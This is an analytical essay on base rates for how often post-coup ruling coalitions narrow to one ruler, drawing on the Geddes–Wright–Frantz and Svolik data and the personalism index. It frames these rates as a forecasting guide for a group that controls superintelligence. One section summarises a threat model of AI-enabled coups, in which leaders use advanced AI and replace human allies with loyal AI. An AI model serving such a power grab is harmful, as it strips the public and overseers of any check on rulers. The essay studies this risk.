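# How often ruling coalitions narrow to one ruler after a seizure of power, and what this predicts for a group controlling superintelligence

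## What it means for a ruling coalition to narrow to one ruler

Dictatorships are usually founded by a group. A few officers plan a coup, or the leaders of a party win an election and then outlaw their rivals, and one of them takes the top post. In some regimes he remains answerable to the others, while in others he removes them, or keeps them on without any real say, until nobody around him can stop him. Political scientists have coded enough of the dictatorships since 1946 to estimate roughly how often this happens.

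On 26 October 1972, soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) overthrew the three politicians who were taking turns as head of the country. Junior officers had plotted the coup and invited Major Mathieu Kérékou, who outranked them, to lead it. Three years later, none of the plotters was left in the government. Kérékou had put several of them in prison and had apparently had one killed, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz recount in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018).

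Kérékou did not rule alone at first. According to Geddes and colleagues, he dismissed the senior officers, filled his cabinet with junior ones and consulted a military council that included the army's main factions. He faced several coup attempts in his first two years. In 1974 he began to build a civilian party, with six close friends as its politburo, and with its support he moved the most threatening officers out of posts from which they could have attacked him. The University of Central Arkansas' *Dahomey/Benin (1960-present)*, a chronology of the country's crises, lists a failed military rebellion in January 1975 and seven death sentences two months later. That June, Kérékou's guards shot dead Michel Aikpé, his interior minister and one of the 1972 plotters. Kérékou kept control until 1990.

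A *seizure group* is the people who together oust the old government and start a dictatorship, along with their organized supporters. In this case, it was the plotters and the parts of the army that backed them. The *ruling coalition* is the ruler and the allies whose joint support keeps the regime in power. It normally grows out of the seizure group, but its members can differ, as they did when Kérékou brought in party civilians who had played no part in the coup. The *ruler* is whoever holds the top position, whatever his title and however weak he is at first, and the *first ruler* is the first person to lead the regime after the seizure. *Narrowing* is the process by which other members of the coalition lose power to the ruler. Its end point is *sole rule*, at which no ally or group of allies can check or remove him.

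Even the basic facts of a case like this are open to dispute. *Political Dynamics in Benin* (Ronen 1984) agrees that Kérékou did not start the coup, or at least not alone, but says his peers chose him after two lieutenant colonels turned the job down. Ronen also thinks the coup may be better understood as a move by senior officers to prevent a more radical one that junior officers were planning. If so, the junior officers whom Kérékou expelled were rivals from the beginning, and Benin is a weaker example of partners being pushed out by the man they chose. But Kérékou had also dismissed the senior officers at the start, and South African History Online notes that he stayed in office longer than every officer who had helped to put him there.

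It is less clear whether Kérékou achieved sole rule. No ally managed to remove him in seventeen years, which suggests he did. But some soldiers were still trying as late as March 1988, when the government put down another military rebellion. He finally lost power because of widespread popular opposition, but that doesn't count against sole rule, which concerns a ruler's power over his allies and not over the whole of society. Geddes and colleagues make the same distinction when they define personalist dictatorship as a regime in which the leader has concentrated power at the expense of his closest supporters. Such a leader is strong relative to the rest of the elite but may be quite weak relative to the population or foreign powers.

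Geddes and colleagues hold that other elites can always bring a dictator down if they act together. Taken literally, that would mean no historical ruler could have achieved sole rule, so its rate would be zero by definition. It is more useful to say that someone rules alone when his allies cannot, as things stand, combine well enough to check or remove him.

### The question a forecaster has to ask

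There are many cases like Kérékou's. Chilean plotters reportedly chose General Augusto Pinochet, who had joined their conspiracy late, because he seemed uncharismatic and legalistic. In Malawi, young nationalists recruited Hastings Banda, a doctor who had worked abroad for more than twenty years, because they assumed he could have no long-term political ambitions. Banda forced them into exile and ruled for over thirty years.

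Stories like these show that the thing happens. They can't show how often, because each of them earned its place on the list by ending the way it did. A rate also needs the groups in which no such thing occurred, like the Turkish generals who took power in 1980. As Geddes and colleagues describe it, the Turkish high command ruled through a council of service chiefs and then organized an orderly return to civilian government. So the question has to be put in a form that counts both kinds of case: **of the groups that seize power, what share reach sole rule, and within how many years?**

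How often ruling coalitions narrow to one ruler is a *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. In a hypothetical example, if 100 groups seized power and 40 of them came under sole rule within ten years, the ten-year base rate would be 40 percent. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the next group should start from that number and adjust it only for a reason.

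The cases a forecaster counts as comparable form the *reference class*, and different choices can give very different answers. Imagine someone in Dahomey in October 1972, wondering what would become of Major Kérékou's new government. The obvious comparison was with the country's earlier military governments. Officers had taken power in 1965, 1967 and 1969. According to Geddes and colleagues, coups ended the first two regimes after about two years each, and the officers of 1969 gave power back to civilians in 1970 because they could not find a way to share it among themselves. None of the three had produced a lasting one-man regime, so the base rate was zero out of three, which would have led to the wrong forecast for Kérékou.

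The comparison was reasonable because it held the country, the army and the decade fixed. But three cases are very few. If the true rate were 40 percent, three misses in a row would still occur about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). Widening the class to all coups, or to all seizures of power, adds many more cases and makes the rate steadier, but the added cases look less and less like the one at hand. Geddes and colleagues' seizure groups include officers who stage coups, parties that win a fair election and then disable the opposition, armed insurgents, and families that conquered a territory or received one from a departing colonial power. No rule determines how wide the class should be, so a careful forecaster tries several classes and checks how much the answers differ.

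The remaining choice is the *time horizon*, the number of years within which the outcome has to occur to count. One year after the coup, Kérékou was still consulting his military council, but two years later the plotters were out. Islam Karimov, the last Communist Party leader of Soviet Uzbekistan, took longer. He stayed on as ruler when the country became independent in 1991, backed by the heads of its powerful regional clans, who took him for their puppet. By 1993 he had banned the old ruling party and abolished the vice-presidency, ending the ambitions of the clan leader who held it. He dismissed the strongest clan leader, Jurabekov, in 1998, but had to take him back a few months later, after an assassination attempt that was widely blamed on Jurabekov, and did not remove him for good until 2004.

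Within three years of the seizure of power, Benin might count as having narrowed to one ruler, but Uzbekistan does not. Within fifteen years, both might count. A claim that groups "usually" end up under one man therefore means little without a specified number of years. The Uzbek case also shows that narrowing can temporarily reverse, so measuring it in only one year may mislead.

### Fewer allies, weaker allies, or a new ruler

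People use "narrowing" loosely for three different events, and a forecaster who mixes them up will count the wrong thing.

The most visible form of narrowing is a fall in the number of people who share power, because expulsions, arrests and executions leave evidence that outsiders can find. Groups that seize power are often large, since a coup needs much of the officer corps to at least acquiesce. Some of those who helped cannot remove the ruler afterwards, so he can drop them and keep their share of the spoils.

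Counting a coalition's members can mislead, however. In Benin, Kérékou's inner circle took in more civilians over the years while he removed the officers who could threaten him. Because the civilians were less able to hurt him than the officers they displaced, a count of members could have wrongly suggested that power was spreading.

Allies can also lose influence while keeping their positions. Most Uzbek clans kept supporting Karimov through the 1990s, and the larger ones retained rich holdings in oil, cotton and banking, while he gained increasing personal control over appointments. In Zambia, Kenneth Kaunda personally chose the members of his ruling party's executive committee until 1967. Such a committee may meet regularly with every seat filled and still be unable to refuse its leader anything. Geddes and colleagues note that this loss of influence is harder for outsiders to observe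 than a drop in the number of groups in the coalition. Counting only purges would therefore underestimate how often coalitions narrow. This is one reason researchers have built yearly scores of a ruler's power over his allies, such as the personalism index.

Narrowing, as defined above, covers both expulsion and loss of influence, and rulers often pursue the two together. It does not cover replacing one ruler with another. Geddes and colleagues treat a regime as a continuous period in which the same group controls the government under the same basic rules, so one regime can outlive several rulers, as in China under the Communist Party. By their figures, only about half of dictators' exits coincide with the end of the regime. In the other half, the regime continues under a new ruler, and insiders bring about nearly all of these changes. Roughly a quarter are coups, and most of the rest come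 from deaths, party decisions and term limits that the inner circle enforces.

A ruler's replacement can even be evidence against sole rule. In 1970 the ruling family of Oman had Sultan Said's son oust him, with British support, which showed that the sultan's relatives could still remove him. How a ruler leaves therefore matters, because a death in office doesn't show that anyone could have removed him.

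But a new ruler may also start the narrowing again. Paul Biya peacefully succeeded Ahmadou Ahidjo as ruler of Cameroon and soon began concentrating power in his own southern ethnic group, at the expense of the broader coalition he had inherited. Geddes and colleagues code his government as a new regime for that reason. A forecaster has to decide whether to count only narrowing under the first ruler, or narrowing at any time while the group governs. The second count will be at least as high, because it also includes groups that kept control of their first ruler but lost it to a successor.

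### Why the question is now about AI as well

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a new reason to study these old juntas. It argues that a very small group, or just one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Forethought considers the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to do so. The paper focuses on AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all tasks, including those needed to gain and hold power, would be more capable still.

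If a group did seize power this way, it would matter a great deal whether it stayed a group. Five people who need one another's consent have to bargain, and any of them might refuse to go along with the others' worst ideas. They could still agree on an atrocity, but a sole ruler needs nobody's agreement. His rule might also last. Forethought warns that a coup leader could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. Kérékou's monopoly ended after seventeen years, when the public turned on him. The public may have no such chance here, and the first few years of bargaining inside the group could settle who rules for a very long time.

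No group with superintelligence has yet divided up power, so forecasts have to start from the record of human dictatorships. The forecaster chooses a measure of the ruler's power over his allies, decides what level counts as sole rule, and finds how often and how soon past rulers reached it. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for the kind of group, because a disciplined army and a loose set of factions behave differently, and corrects for rulers like Kérékou's predecessors, who fell before anyone could learn how much power they would have taken. Finally, the forecaster must judge how much of the resulting figure applies to a ruler whose soldiers, police and clerks might be machines.

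## How datasets measure a ruler's power over his allies

Researchers can't observe a ruler's power over his allies directly, so they infer it from recorded facts, such as who commands the secret police or which officers are imprisoned. They disagree about which facts to use and how often to reassess a regime, and both choices affect estimates of how often coalitions narrow to one ruler. A measure that gives each regime a single rating can't show whether its coalition narrowed in three years or in fifteen.

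### One label per regime

In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorted dictatorships by who held power. Some were ruled by a dominant party and others by the military as an institution. She called the rest personalist, meaning that neither a strong party nor a unified military could restrain the ruler. Her list left out monarchies and every autocratic period of less than three years. It would make a poor reference class for seizures of power, because it omits the groups that failed fastest.

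Geddes, Wright and Frantz published a much fuller list in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), and it has become the standard one. It contains 280 autocratic regimes that existed at some point between 1946 and 2010, in independent countries with more than one million inhabitants in 2009. The regimes span 4,587 country-years (one country in one year). Some began well before 1946, like the Iranian monarchy founded in 1925, so the yearly records don't cover their first years, when the ruling coalition may have narrowed.

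Under the coding rules, a regime can start in three ways:

- Someone takes executive power by undemocratic means.
- An elected government changes the rules to limit competition in later elections, for example by arresting opposition politicians.
- The military lets an election go ahead but bans parties that many people would vote for, or dictates policy in important areas.

A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different kind of group replaces it, or when the rulers change the basic rules about who may lead. Years of foreign occupation, anarchy, or provisional government during a transition to democracy don't count as autocratic.

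Geddes and colleagues must use some judgment to decide whether a coup starts a new regime. If the new ruler comes from the old one's inner circle, they record a change of ruler within the same regime. If the coup also changes the group that rulers come from, say from officers of one ethnic group to officers of another, they record a new regime. Any count of seizure groups based on their list therefore depends on their decisions about where one group ends and the next begins.

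Each regime then gets one label for its whole duration: dominant-party, military, personalist, monarchic, oligarchic, indirect military, or a hybrid of the first three. The label depends on who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is personalist if a narrow group around one man controls these, whether or not he is a soldier.

A rival dataset by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland uses a simpler rule and treats a dictatorship as military if its ruler has ever served in the armed forces. But that rule puts a general who answers to his fellow officers in the same class as one who has jailed them. Geddes and colleagues use a more complicated procedure to separate the two. Their coders supply facts, such as whether the dictator has had other officers killed, and the three authors decide what those facts imply about who rules.

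By this coding, the share of dictatorships labelled personalist rose steadily after 1946. By 2010 it rivalled the share of dominant-party regimes, which had been the most common type for most of the period. The personalist share differs from the base rate of sole rule for two reasons. It counts the regimes in existence at a given time, so a dictatorship that lasted forty years is counted far more often than a junta that fell after eighteen months. A regime can also be labelled personalist while the ruler's allies still have some means of removing him.

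### Svolik's objection and the move to a yearly score

Milan Svolik, another political scientist, criticized typologies of this kind in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). Escribà-Folch and Timoneda quote his complaint in *Personalism in Dictatorships* that the categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". "Military" describes who the rulers are, "single-party" describes the organization they rule through, and "personalist" describes how power is divided among them. A general who seizes power with a junta, founds a ruling party and eventually stops consulting either would fit all three labels. To choose one, a coder has to weigh characteristics that have no common scale, which Svolik calls "incommensurable".

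He also argued that this makes it very hard to say when a military or single-party dictatorship has become a personalist one. This is the more damaging criticism for a base rate with a time horizon. If the general above shared power for eight years and then ruled alone for twelve, a single label covers all twenty years and doesn't record the eight years of shared power. A hybrid label such as "military-personalist" records that both descriptions fit, but not when the change happened.

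The labels are still usable for comparing kinds of regime. Geddes and colleagues offered them only as a convenience, since their dates for the start and end of regimes don't depend on them. In *How Dictatorships Work*, they largely accept the criticism about timing. They treat personalism as a trait that every dictatorship has to some degree, and they score it for every year. Wright goes further in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), estimating party dominance, military rule and personalism as three separate dimensions that can each change over time, so the general can score high on all three instead of needing a single label.

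### The eight indicators

The yearly score is the personalism index. It rests on eight observable signs that a ruler has gained power at the expense of his party or his army. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda divide them into two groups of four. The party group asks whether:

- access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the ruler;
- he created a new support party after seizing power;
- he controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
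- that committee is absent, or merely approves his decisions.

The military group asks whether:

- he personally controls the security apparatus;
- he promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his own support group, or forces others to retire;
- he has created a paramilitary force, presidential guard or new security service loyal to himself;
- he has imprisoned or killed officers from other groups without a fair trial.

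A coder would answer yes to several questions about Kérékou's first three years in Benin, including those on his new party and the killing of the plotter Michel Aikpé. The coder would not have to guess how powerful Kérékou felt or what his ministers privately thought of him.

However, visible acts are an imperfect measure of power. A purge shows that a ruler could jail officers, but also that he considered some of them worth jailing. A ruler whose allies never dared to organize might not need a purge, and would then score lower on that indicator than a less secure ruler who carried one out. Secrecy also makes power harder to measure, because outsiders may not learn for years who really chose a party's executive.

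### From eight answers to one score

The personalism index combines its eight indicators using a two-parameter item response model. This method is best known from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Here it estimates a ruler's power over his allies from the eight indicators. Unlike a simple count of yes answers, the model does not treat every indicator as equally informative. Jessica Weeks used a measure similar to a count, the proportion of Geddes's original questions answered yes, although Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that it varies little during a ruler's time in office.

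For each indicator, the model gives the probability of a yes as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ruler's unobserved power in that year. The parameter b, called the difficulty, is the level of power at which a yes becomes as likely as a no. Signs that only very powerful rulers tend to show have a high b. The parameter a, the discrimination, sets how sharply the probability rises as power increases. The model estimates a and b for every indicator along with θ for every ruler and year, and researchers then put the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

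An example with invented numbers shows how a sign's rarity affects the estimate of a ruler's power. Suppose there are only two signs, a common one with b = −1 and a rare one with b = 1, and that a = 2 for both. A ruler of middling power (θ = 0) has an 88 percent chance of showing the common sign and a 12 percent chance of showing the rare one. Suppose also that θ can only be −1, 0 or 1, and that all three are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. The average estimate of θ then starts at 0 and changes as follows.

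| Evidence about the ruler | Estimated θ |
|---|---|
| Common sign present, rare sign unknown | 0.20 |
| Rare sign present, common sign unknown | 0.76 |
| Neither sign present | −0.80 |
| Only the common sign present | 0 |
| Only the rare sign present | 0 |
| Both signs present | 0.80 |

On its own, the rare sign raises the estimate of a ruler's power much more than the common sign does, because weak rulers almost never show it. Observing the common sign changes the estimate little, since most rulers show it.

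The rulers in the fourth and fifth rows get the same score, even though only the second has the rare sign. That sign raises his estimate, but he lacks a sign that almost every powerful ruler has, which lowers it by the same amount. In the two-parameter model, once all the answers are known, the score depends only on the sum of the a values for the indicators answered yes. Rarity determines how much we can infer from a single sign when the others are unknown, but a sign's weight in a complete record is its discrimination, a. If the rare sign had a = 3, the ruler who showed only that sign would score higher than the one who showed only the common sign.

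Adding up evidence in this way lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A ruler who controls his party but not his army can get much the same score as one who controls his army but not his party. For sole rule, the weakest area may matter most, because officers who can still act together may be able to remove a ruler however obedient his politburo is. The party and military indicators are therefore worth checking separately before treating a middling or fairly high score as a sign that a ruler is safe from his allies.

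The model also assumes that each indicator means the same thing in every country. A new presidential guard may be a desperate precaution in a country with a coup every few years, but a sign of real dominance in a calmer one. The standard version of the model gives both the same weight.

### Reading a score

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a score places a ruler relative to the other rulers in the data. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70 percent chance that he governs alone, or that he holds 70 percent of the power. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 may not represent the same loss for his allies as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8.

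Personalism indices also have no score at which sole rule begins. In *The Personalist Penalty* (2025, revised January 2026), a study of economic growth, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu note that most such measures have "no natural scaling", and they divide autocracies into personalist and institutionalized ones at the index's sample median. That is reasonable for comparing growth rates, but it cannot show how common one-man rule is, because a median cut puts about half of the observations above the line whatever the rulers were like. A base rate for sole rule needs a threshold with some independent justification, and preferably results for several thresholds.

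High personalism doesn't mean harsh or complete control over society either. Blattman and colleagues describe the Soviet Union after Stalin as a hard autocracy with relatively institutionalized power, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a softer regime with highly concentrated power. Wright likewise finds that his dimensions of autocratic rule are statistically unrelated to the usual measures of democracy.

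Geddes and colleagues code each year as it stood on 1 January, while most other datasets that specify a date use 31 December. Kérékou's regime, which began in October 1972, would therefore first appear in the row for 1973, and the killing of Aikpé in June 1975 could first affect the row for 1976. Blattman and colleagues correct for this by shifting the data one year. Without the shift, every change appears up to a year late, which is a large error when measuring whether a coalition narrowed within three years. A regime that began in February and collapsed that November would get no yearly score, because it did not exist on any 1 January.

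### Svolik's record of rulers and coalitions

Even a perfectly dated score wouldn't show whether allies could have removed the ruler. Svolik's data instead record what happened to rulers, covering 708 periods in office in about 135 countries between 1946 and 2008. For each period, they give the dates and manner of entry and exit, whether soldiers openly took part, and whether there was violence. In 361 cases the ruler entered office outside any written or customary rules, mostly through coups. These cases are the natural starting point for a study of seizures of power.

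A "coup" in these data is the removal of a ruler by a conspiracy that uses or threatens force and is led by the military or other members of the elite, so civilians can carry one out. Svolik counts a military mutiny with mass public participation as a revolt, and he puts assassinations that weren't part of an organized attempt to replace the ruler in their own category. Natural deaths, elections and agreed departures at the end of a term each have separate codes. Just under a tenth of the rulers were still in office when the data end. Their eventual fate is unknown, so counting them as never removed would bias an estimated rate of removal.

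The data also record whether each new ruler had belonged to the previous government, to the opposition or to neither. Researchers can therefore follow a ruling coalition through several rulers, until one comes from outside the previous government.

Svolik's theory distinguishes a *contested autocracy*, in which allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, from an *established autocracy*, in which they no longer can. His data don't classify individual years as one or the other. Only a removal by insiders shows which state a regime was in, because if a ruler dies naturally after twenty quiet years, his allies may have been powerless or simply content. The personalism index helps with such cases, and the exit records help check whether rulers with high scores are in fact safer from their allies.

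### Other measures, and how little they agree

Gandhi and Sumner's index of power consolidation (2020) is the closest alternative to the personalism index. Both use an item response model and vary from year to year. According to Blattman and colleagues, Gandhi and Sumner's index draws on how many posts the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold political office, and the origins of the parties associated with him. It covers coercion less than the personalism index does. It also smooths each ruler's scores over time, which reduces noise but can obscure a sudden purge. Its coverage ends in 2008.

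Other researchers have used time in office as a sign of personal power. Magaloni, Chu and Min take each ruler's share of the regime's years so far, square the shares and add them up. A regime with two rulers who each served five years scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while a regime that has had only one ruler always scores 1. Every new junta therefore starts with the maximum score, even though its ruler may be weakest then. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also object that long tenure is partly a result of consolidating power and is therefore a poor measure of it.

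Xavier Márquez combined several approaches in an index for his book *Non-democratic Politics* (2016). It includes tenure, other scholars' judgments about which regimes were personal, and ratings of how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive. It also covers democracies and runs to 2015. The ratings dominate the index, which is most closely tied to judicial constraints and only weakly to the tenure measure above. This makes it less useful for studying juntas, because a new dictator's fellow officers are usually better placed than judges to stop him.

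Blattman and colleagues compared six measures and had to choose a dividing line for each.

| Measure | What it draws on | What counts as personalist |
|---|---|---|
| Geddes and colleagues' regime types | One label per regime | A personalist label, alone or in a hybrid |
| Personalism index | Eight signs of control over party and army | Above the sample median |
| Gandhi and Sumner | Posts, relatives in office, origins of parties | Above zero, the midpoint the model starts from |
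| Polity, a long-running dataset on political institutions | Institutional limits on the chief executive | The lowest score |
| V-Dem, a project based largely on expert ratings | Courts, legislature and other oversight bodies | Above the sample median |
| Henisz's veto players | Branches of government able to block policy | No effective veto, true of 75 percent of autocratic observations |

Among autocracies, the correlations between these measures range from 0.12 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 to 0.92. The personalism index and Gandhi and Sumner's measure are meant to capture nearly the same thing, but they correlate at only about 0.13. All six measures rate Pinochet's Chile as personalist, though from slightly different dates. They give conflicting results for China under Mao, as do the two measures by Geddes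 and colleagues for Iran.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Blattman and colleagues find using Gandhi and Sumner's measure that a move to personalist rule reduces income by about one percent in its first year, relative to institutionalized autocracy, but they find no clear effect using the personalism index. Estimates of how often coalitions narrow to one ruler could be just as sensitive to the choice of measure, so an estimate that appears under only one measure deserves little confidence.

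The personalism index is still the best measure to start with for tracking how a coalition narrows after a seizure of power. Half of its indicators concern soldiers and police, who are the most likely to remove a new ruler, and it doesn't smooth out abrupt changes. In case comparisons reported by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, it also traced the gradual rise of individual dictators better than Gandhi and Sumner's index did. Gandhi and Sumner's index is more useful as a check.

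### Coverage after 2010

The main series are out of date. The data catalogue of the Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg still lists the regime data as covering 280 regimes from 1946 to 2010. *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, Erica Frantz's page for the project, gives the same years. The 2026 revision of Blattman and colleagues' analysis also stops in 2010.

V-Dem's ratings continue, but they mainly concern formal and legal checks. A newer automated index, on a data site also titled *Personalism in Dictatorships*, scores 497 leaders on signs such as statues, banknote portraits and a lack of term limits. It gives each leader one score for his whole career, so it can't show when a leader's power changed, and it often treats missing documentation as evidence that a sign was absent.

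The yearly index therefore doesn't cover Xi Jinping's concentration of power in China, perhaps the most closely watched recent case of narrowing. A forecaster can answer the eight questions for Xi by hand. To turn the answers into a score comparable with the older ones, the forecaster would also need the model's estimated a and b for each indicator, and would have to assume that the indicators still mean what they meant before 2010.

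## How often and how fast first rulers gain power

About 41 percent of first rulers increased their power over their allies in their first three years, according to Geddes and colleagues. This is the best base rate to start from when forecasting whether a coalition will narrow after a seizure of power. Geddes and colleagues also report that 28 percent of rulers made large early gains, while Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that 80 percent took at least one step to increase their personal power. All three figures are based on the same eight yearly indicators of a ruler's control over his party and army, but they differ because each counts a different event in a different set of rulers.

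### What the three rates count

| Share | Out of | Event | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 percent | First rulers | Gained personal power | First three years |
| 28 percent | 312 rulers, first or later, who lasted more than three years | Made a large gain on the personalism index | First three years |
| 80 percent | 466 rulers, first or later | Made at least one personalizing move | Whole time in office |

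The 41 percent figure has the most useful denominator, because it covers only the people who led a regime straight after the seizure of power. Its weakness is that Geddes and colleagues don't say in their chapter how large an increase in a ruler's power had to be to count. The 41 percent might include a ruler who took over the promotion of officers but whose allies could still block him by voting against him in the politburo.

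The 28 percent figure, about 87 of 312 rulers, counts a stricter event. Its denominator is also less suitable, because only 53 percent of those rulers, about 165, were first rulers. The others took over an existing regime. The figure is still compatible with the 41 percent. If 41 percent of the first rulers made large gains, that would be about 68 people, leaving about 19 of the 147 later rulers, or 13 percent. A gap of that size would fit the difference Geddes and colleagues find in how fast the two groups gain power. So 28 percent is probably too low for a new regime that survives its first three years.

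To get the 80 percent, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked for the first year between 1950 and 2010 in which each indicator was present for each ruler. They call this a personalizing move. Of the 466 rulers, 373 made at least one and 93 made none. (In their conclusion, they give the share with no moves as 18.6 percent, which would be 93 out of 500, but the difference is too small to matter here.) More rulers made at least one move against the army (353) than against the party (235).

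A single move is a very low threshold. Lee Kuan Yew counts towards the 80 percent, although he made only one move, appointing loyal officers, in the 25 years he governed Singapore after independence. His personalism score was zero, the lowest in the sample, for his entire time in office.

The 80 percent figure also doesn't cover a fixed period. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without making a move, and Sangoulé Lamizana led what is now Burkina Faso for 14. The other 91 rulers who never made a move lasted only 2.7 years on average, and many of them may have left office before they could make one. Rulers who stay in office for a decade or more rarely do so without making a move.

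These figures all count changes in a ruler's power, so none of them gives the share of rulers who reached sole rule. Sole rule is a level of power, and a ruler can gain a good deal of power without reaching it. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) stress the same distinction in their introduction to a journal issue on the subject, treating personalization as a process that need not end in personalist rule.

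The figures put a rough ceiling of 41 percent on the share of first rulers who reach sole rule within three years. Geddes and colleagues find that personalism scores tend to be low in the year after a seizure of power, so nearly every ruler who reaches sole rule within three years must gain power during those years. The exceptions are rulers who start out strong, such as Suharto of Indonesia. Assassinations during an uprising had removed much of the army's top command shortly before the coup that brought him to power, leaving him few senior officers to bargain with. Apart from such cases, the true rate should be below 41 percent, perhaps far below it, since many rulers who gained power will have stopped short of sole rule.

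### The speed of the average gain

To estimate how quickly rulers gain power, Geddes and colleagues fit a regression to the yearly scores. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Personalism = α + β₁ ln(T) + β₂F + β₃ F ln(T) + γ + ε

where T is the number of years the ruler has been in power, and F is 1 for a first ruler and 0 for a later one. The term γ is a separate adjustment for each five-year period. It is there because outsiders may find it easier to observe personal power in recent decades, which could look like a real increase. The error term ε covers everything else.

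For a later ruler, F is zero, so his expected score rises by β₁ each time ln(T) rises by one, while a first ruler's rises by β₁ + β₃. The coefficient β₃ measures how much faster first rulers gain power, and β₂ measures the difference in their starting level. Using the logarithm makes expected gains slow over time, because ln(T) rises by the same amount between years one and two as between years five and ten.

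With all rulers pooled, first rulers gain nearly 0.15 points on the index's 0-to-1 scale in their first three years. Later rulers gain less than half as much.

However, the pooled estimate is flawed because some of the rulers in office in year one are gone by year three. If two rulers have constant scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and the weaker one falls after his first year, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.4 even though neither has gained power.

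Geddes and colleagues deal with this by adding a *ruler fixed effect*, a separate constant for each ruler that absorbs his average level of power. The estimate then comes from comparing each ruler's later years with his own earlier ones, so differences in average power between rulers don't affect it. In the example, both rulers would show a gain of zero.

Adding fixed effects lowers the average three-year gain from nearly 0.15 to almost 0.09 for first rulers, and to less than 0.02 for later rulers. These lower figures better indicate how much power a given ruler is likely to gain, because the pooled figures also reflect differences between the rulers who stayed and those who left.

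Fixed effects remove whatever is constant about a ruler, but an oil boom or a new foreign patron in his second year would still look like the effect of time in office. A ruler who appears in the data for only one year adds nothing to the estimate, because he has no second score to compare with the first. The 0.09 estimate is therefore weak evidence about the rulers who fell fastest, and they need a separate correction.

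Rulers keep gaining power after the third year, but more slowly. Among those who lasted at least four years, first rulers gained another 0.07 points between years four and ten, and later rulers gained about half that. First rulers gained roughly 0.03 points a year through the third year and 0.01 a year afterwards.

The slowdown seems to be real, not just a product of the logarithm. A single logarithmic curve that rises by 0.09 between years one and three has a slope of 0.09 / ln(3), or about 0.08, and would rise by about 0.075 between years four and ten. Geddes and colleagues estimated the later gain separately and got 0.07, so the curve appears to describe the first decade reasonably well. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, who plot average scores by year in office, also find a rapid rise in the first years, with growth slowing after about twenty.

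### What an average gain looks like in practice

The two gains add up to about 0.16 points in ten years. A first ruler who started at 0.2 and followed the average path would be at about 0.36 after a decade. That is roughly the level of an ordinary dictator (the average score across the whole dataset is between 0.37 and 0.38) and far from sole rule.

But few rulers may have followed the average path. If 41 percent of first rulers gained power in three years and the others' scores didn't change overall, the gainers' scores would need to have risen by about 0.22 points each to produce an average of 0.09. This arithmetic is rough, since the two figures may not cover the same rulers. Still, it suggests that a sizeable gain or very little change is more likely than a steady climb of 0.03 a year.

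Timing varies even more between individual cases. Mátyás Rákosi, the first Communist ruler of Hungary, began with a politburo split about equally between his allies from wartime exile in Moscow and members he had not chosen, who had spent the war underground or in jail in Hungary. He used show trials to remove those with their own following, and by the early 1950s he decided who sat on the politburo. In Syria and Paraguay, too, leadership was fairly collegial at first, but power was soon concentrated rapidly. Geddes and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern in their data.

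Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung took much longer. Mao's score rose modestly in the 1950s, fell after the failure of the Great Leap Forward, his drive to industrialize, and then rose sharply in the 1960s during the Cultural Revolution. Kim took power in North Korea in 1948 and made his largest gains in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Geddes and colleagues cite a historian who dates the end of all challenges from within Kim's party to 1968, twenty years after he took over. A study that covered only each man's first three years in office would miss the period when he gained the most power.

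Fewer rulers can be measured over a longer period, because many don't stay in office long enough. In Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's sample, rulers stayed in office for 8.8 years on average, but the median was only 5. The further gain of 0.07 between years four and ten is therefore measured among a shrinking group of rulers. To apply it to a new ruler, a forecaster would also have to account for the chance that he is still in office by then.

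### Why later rulers gain less

Without fixed effects, later rulers gain less than half as much power in their early years as first rulers do. With fixed effects, which compare each ruler only with himself, later rulers gain less than a quarter as much.

Geddes and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the inexperience of a first ruler's allies. These allies know how to command troops or run a party, but they have usually never bargained inside a dictatorship, where no court or constitution will enforce a deal. The new ruler can start spending state money, appointing officials and issuing decrees the day after the seizure, but his allies may need time to see where those decisions lead.

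By the time a second ruler takes over, the survivors have learned from the first struggle, and some have built networks that can act together. Anyone who wants to rule needs their support and has to promise them a larger share of power, but they can enforce this promise only to the extent that they can remove him.

This explanation is plausible, but the regression doesn't measure experience. The gap could also arise because only some regimes survive their first ruler. If those regimes tend to be the ones with an organized party or army that can manage a succession, then later rulers face better organized allies from the start, whether or not those allies have learned anything. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one, the small gains of later rulers are a poor guide to a regime that has just taken power.

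Smaller gains also don't mean that later rulers are weaker, because the comparison starts every ruler at zero and tracks only the power he adds. In North Korea, Kim's son and grandson inherited extremely concentrated power and kept it, so they had little to gain. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's score started below his father's in 2000, then rose as he consolidated his position. In Vietnam, the first ruler, Ho Chi Minh, never concentrated much power in himself, but his successor Lê Duẩn later put his son in charge of the secret police and purged the pro-Chinese factions from the party's elite.

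Cases like Vietnam matter only to a forecast that counts narrowing under any of a regime's rulers.

### The order of the moves

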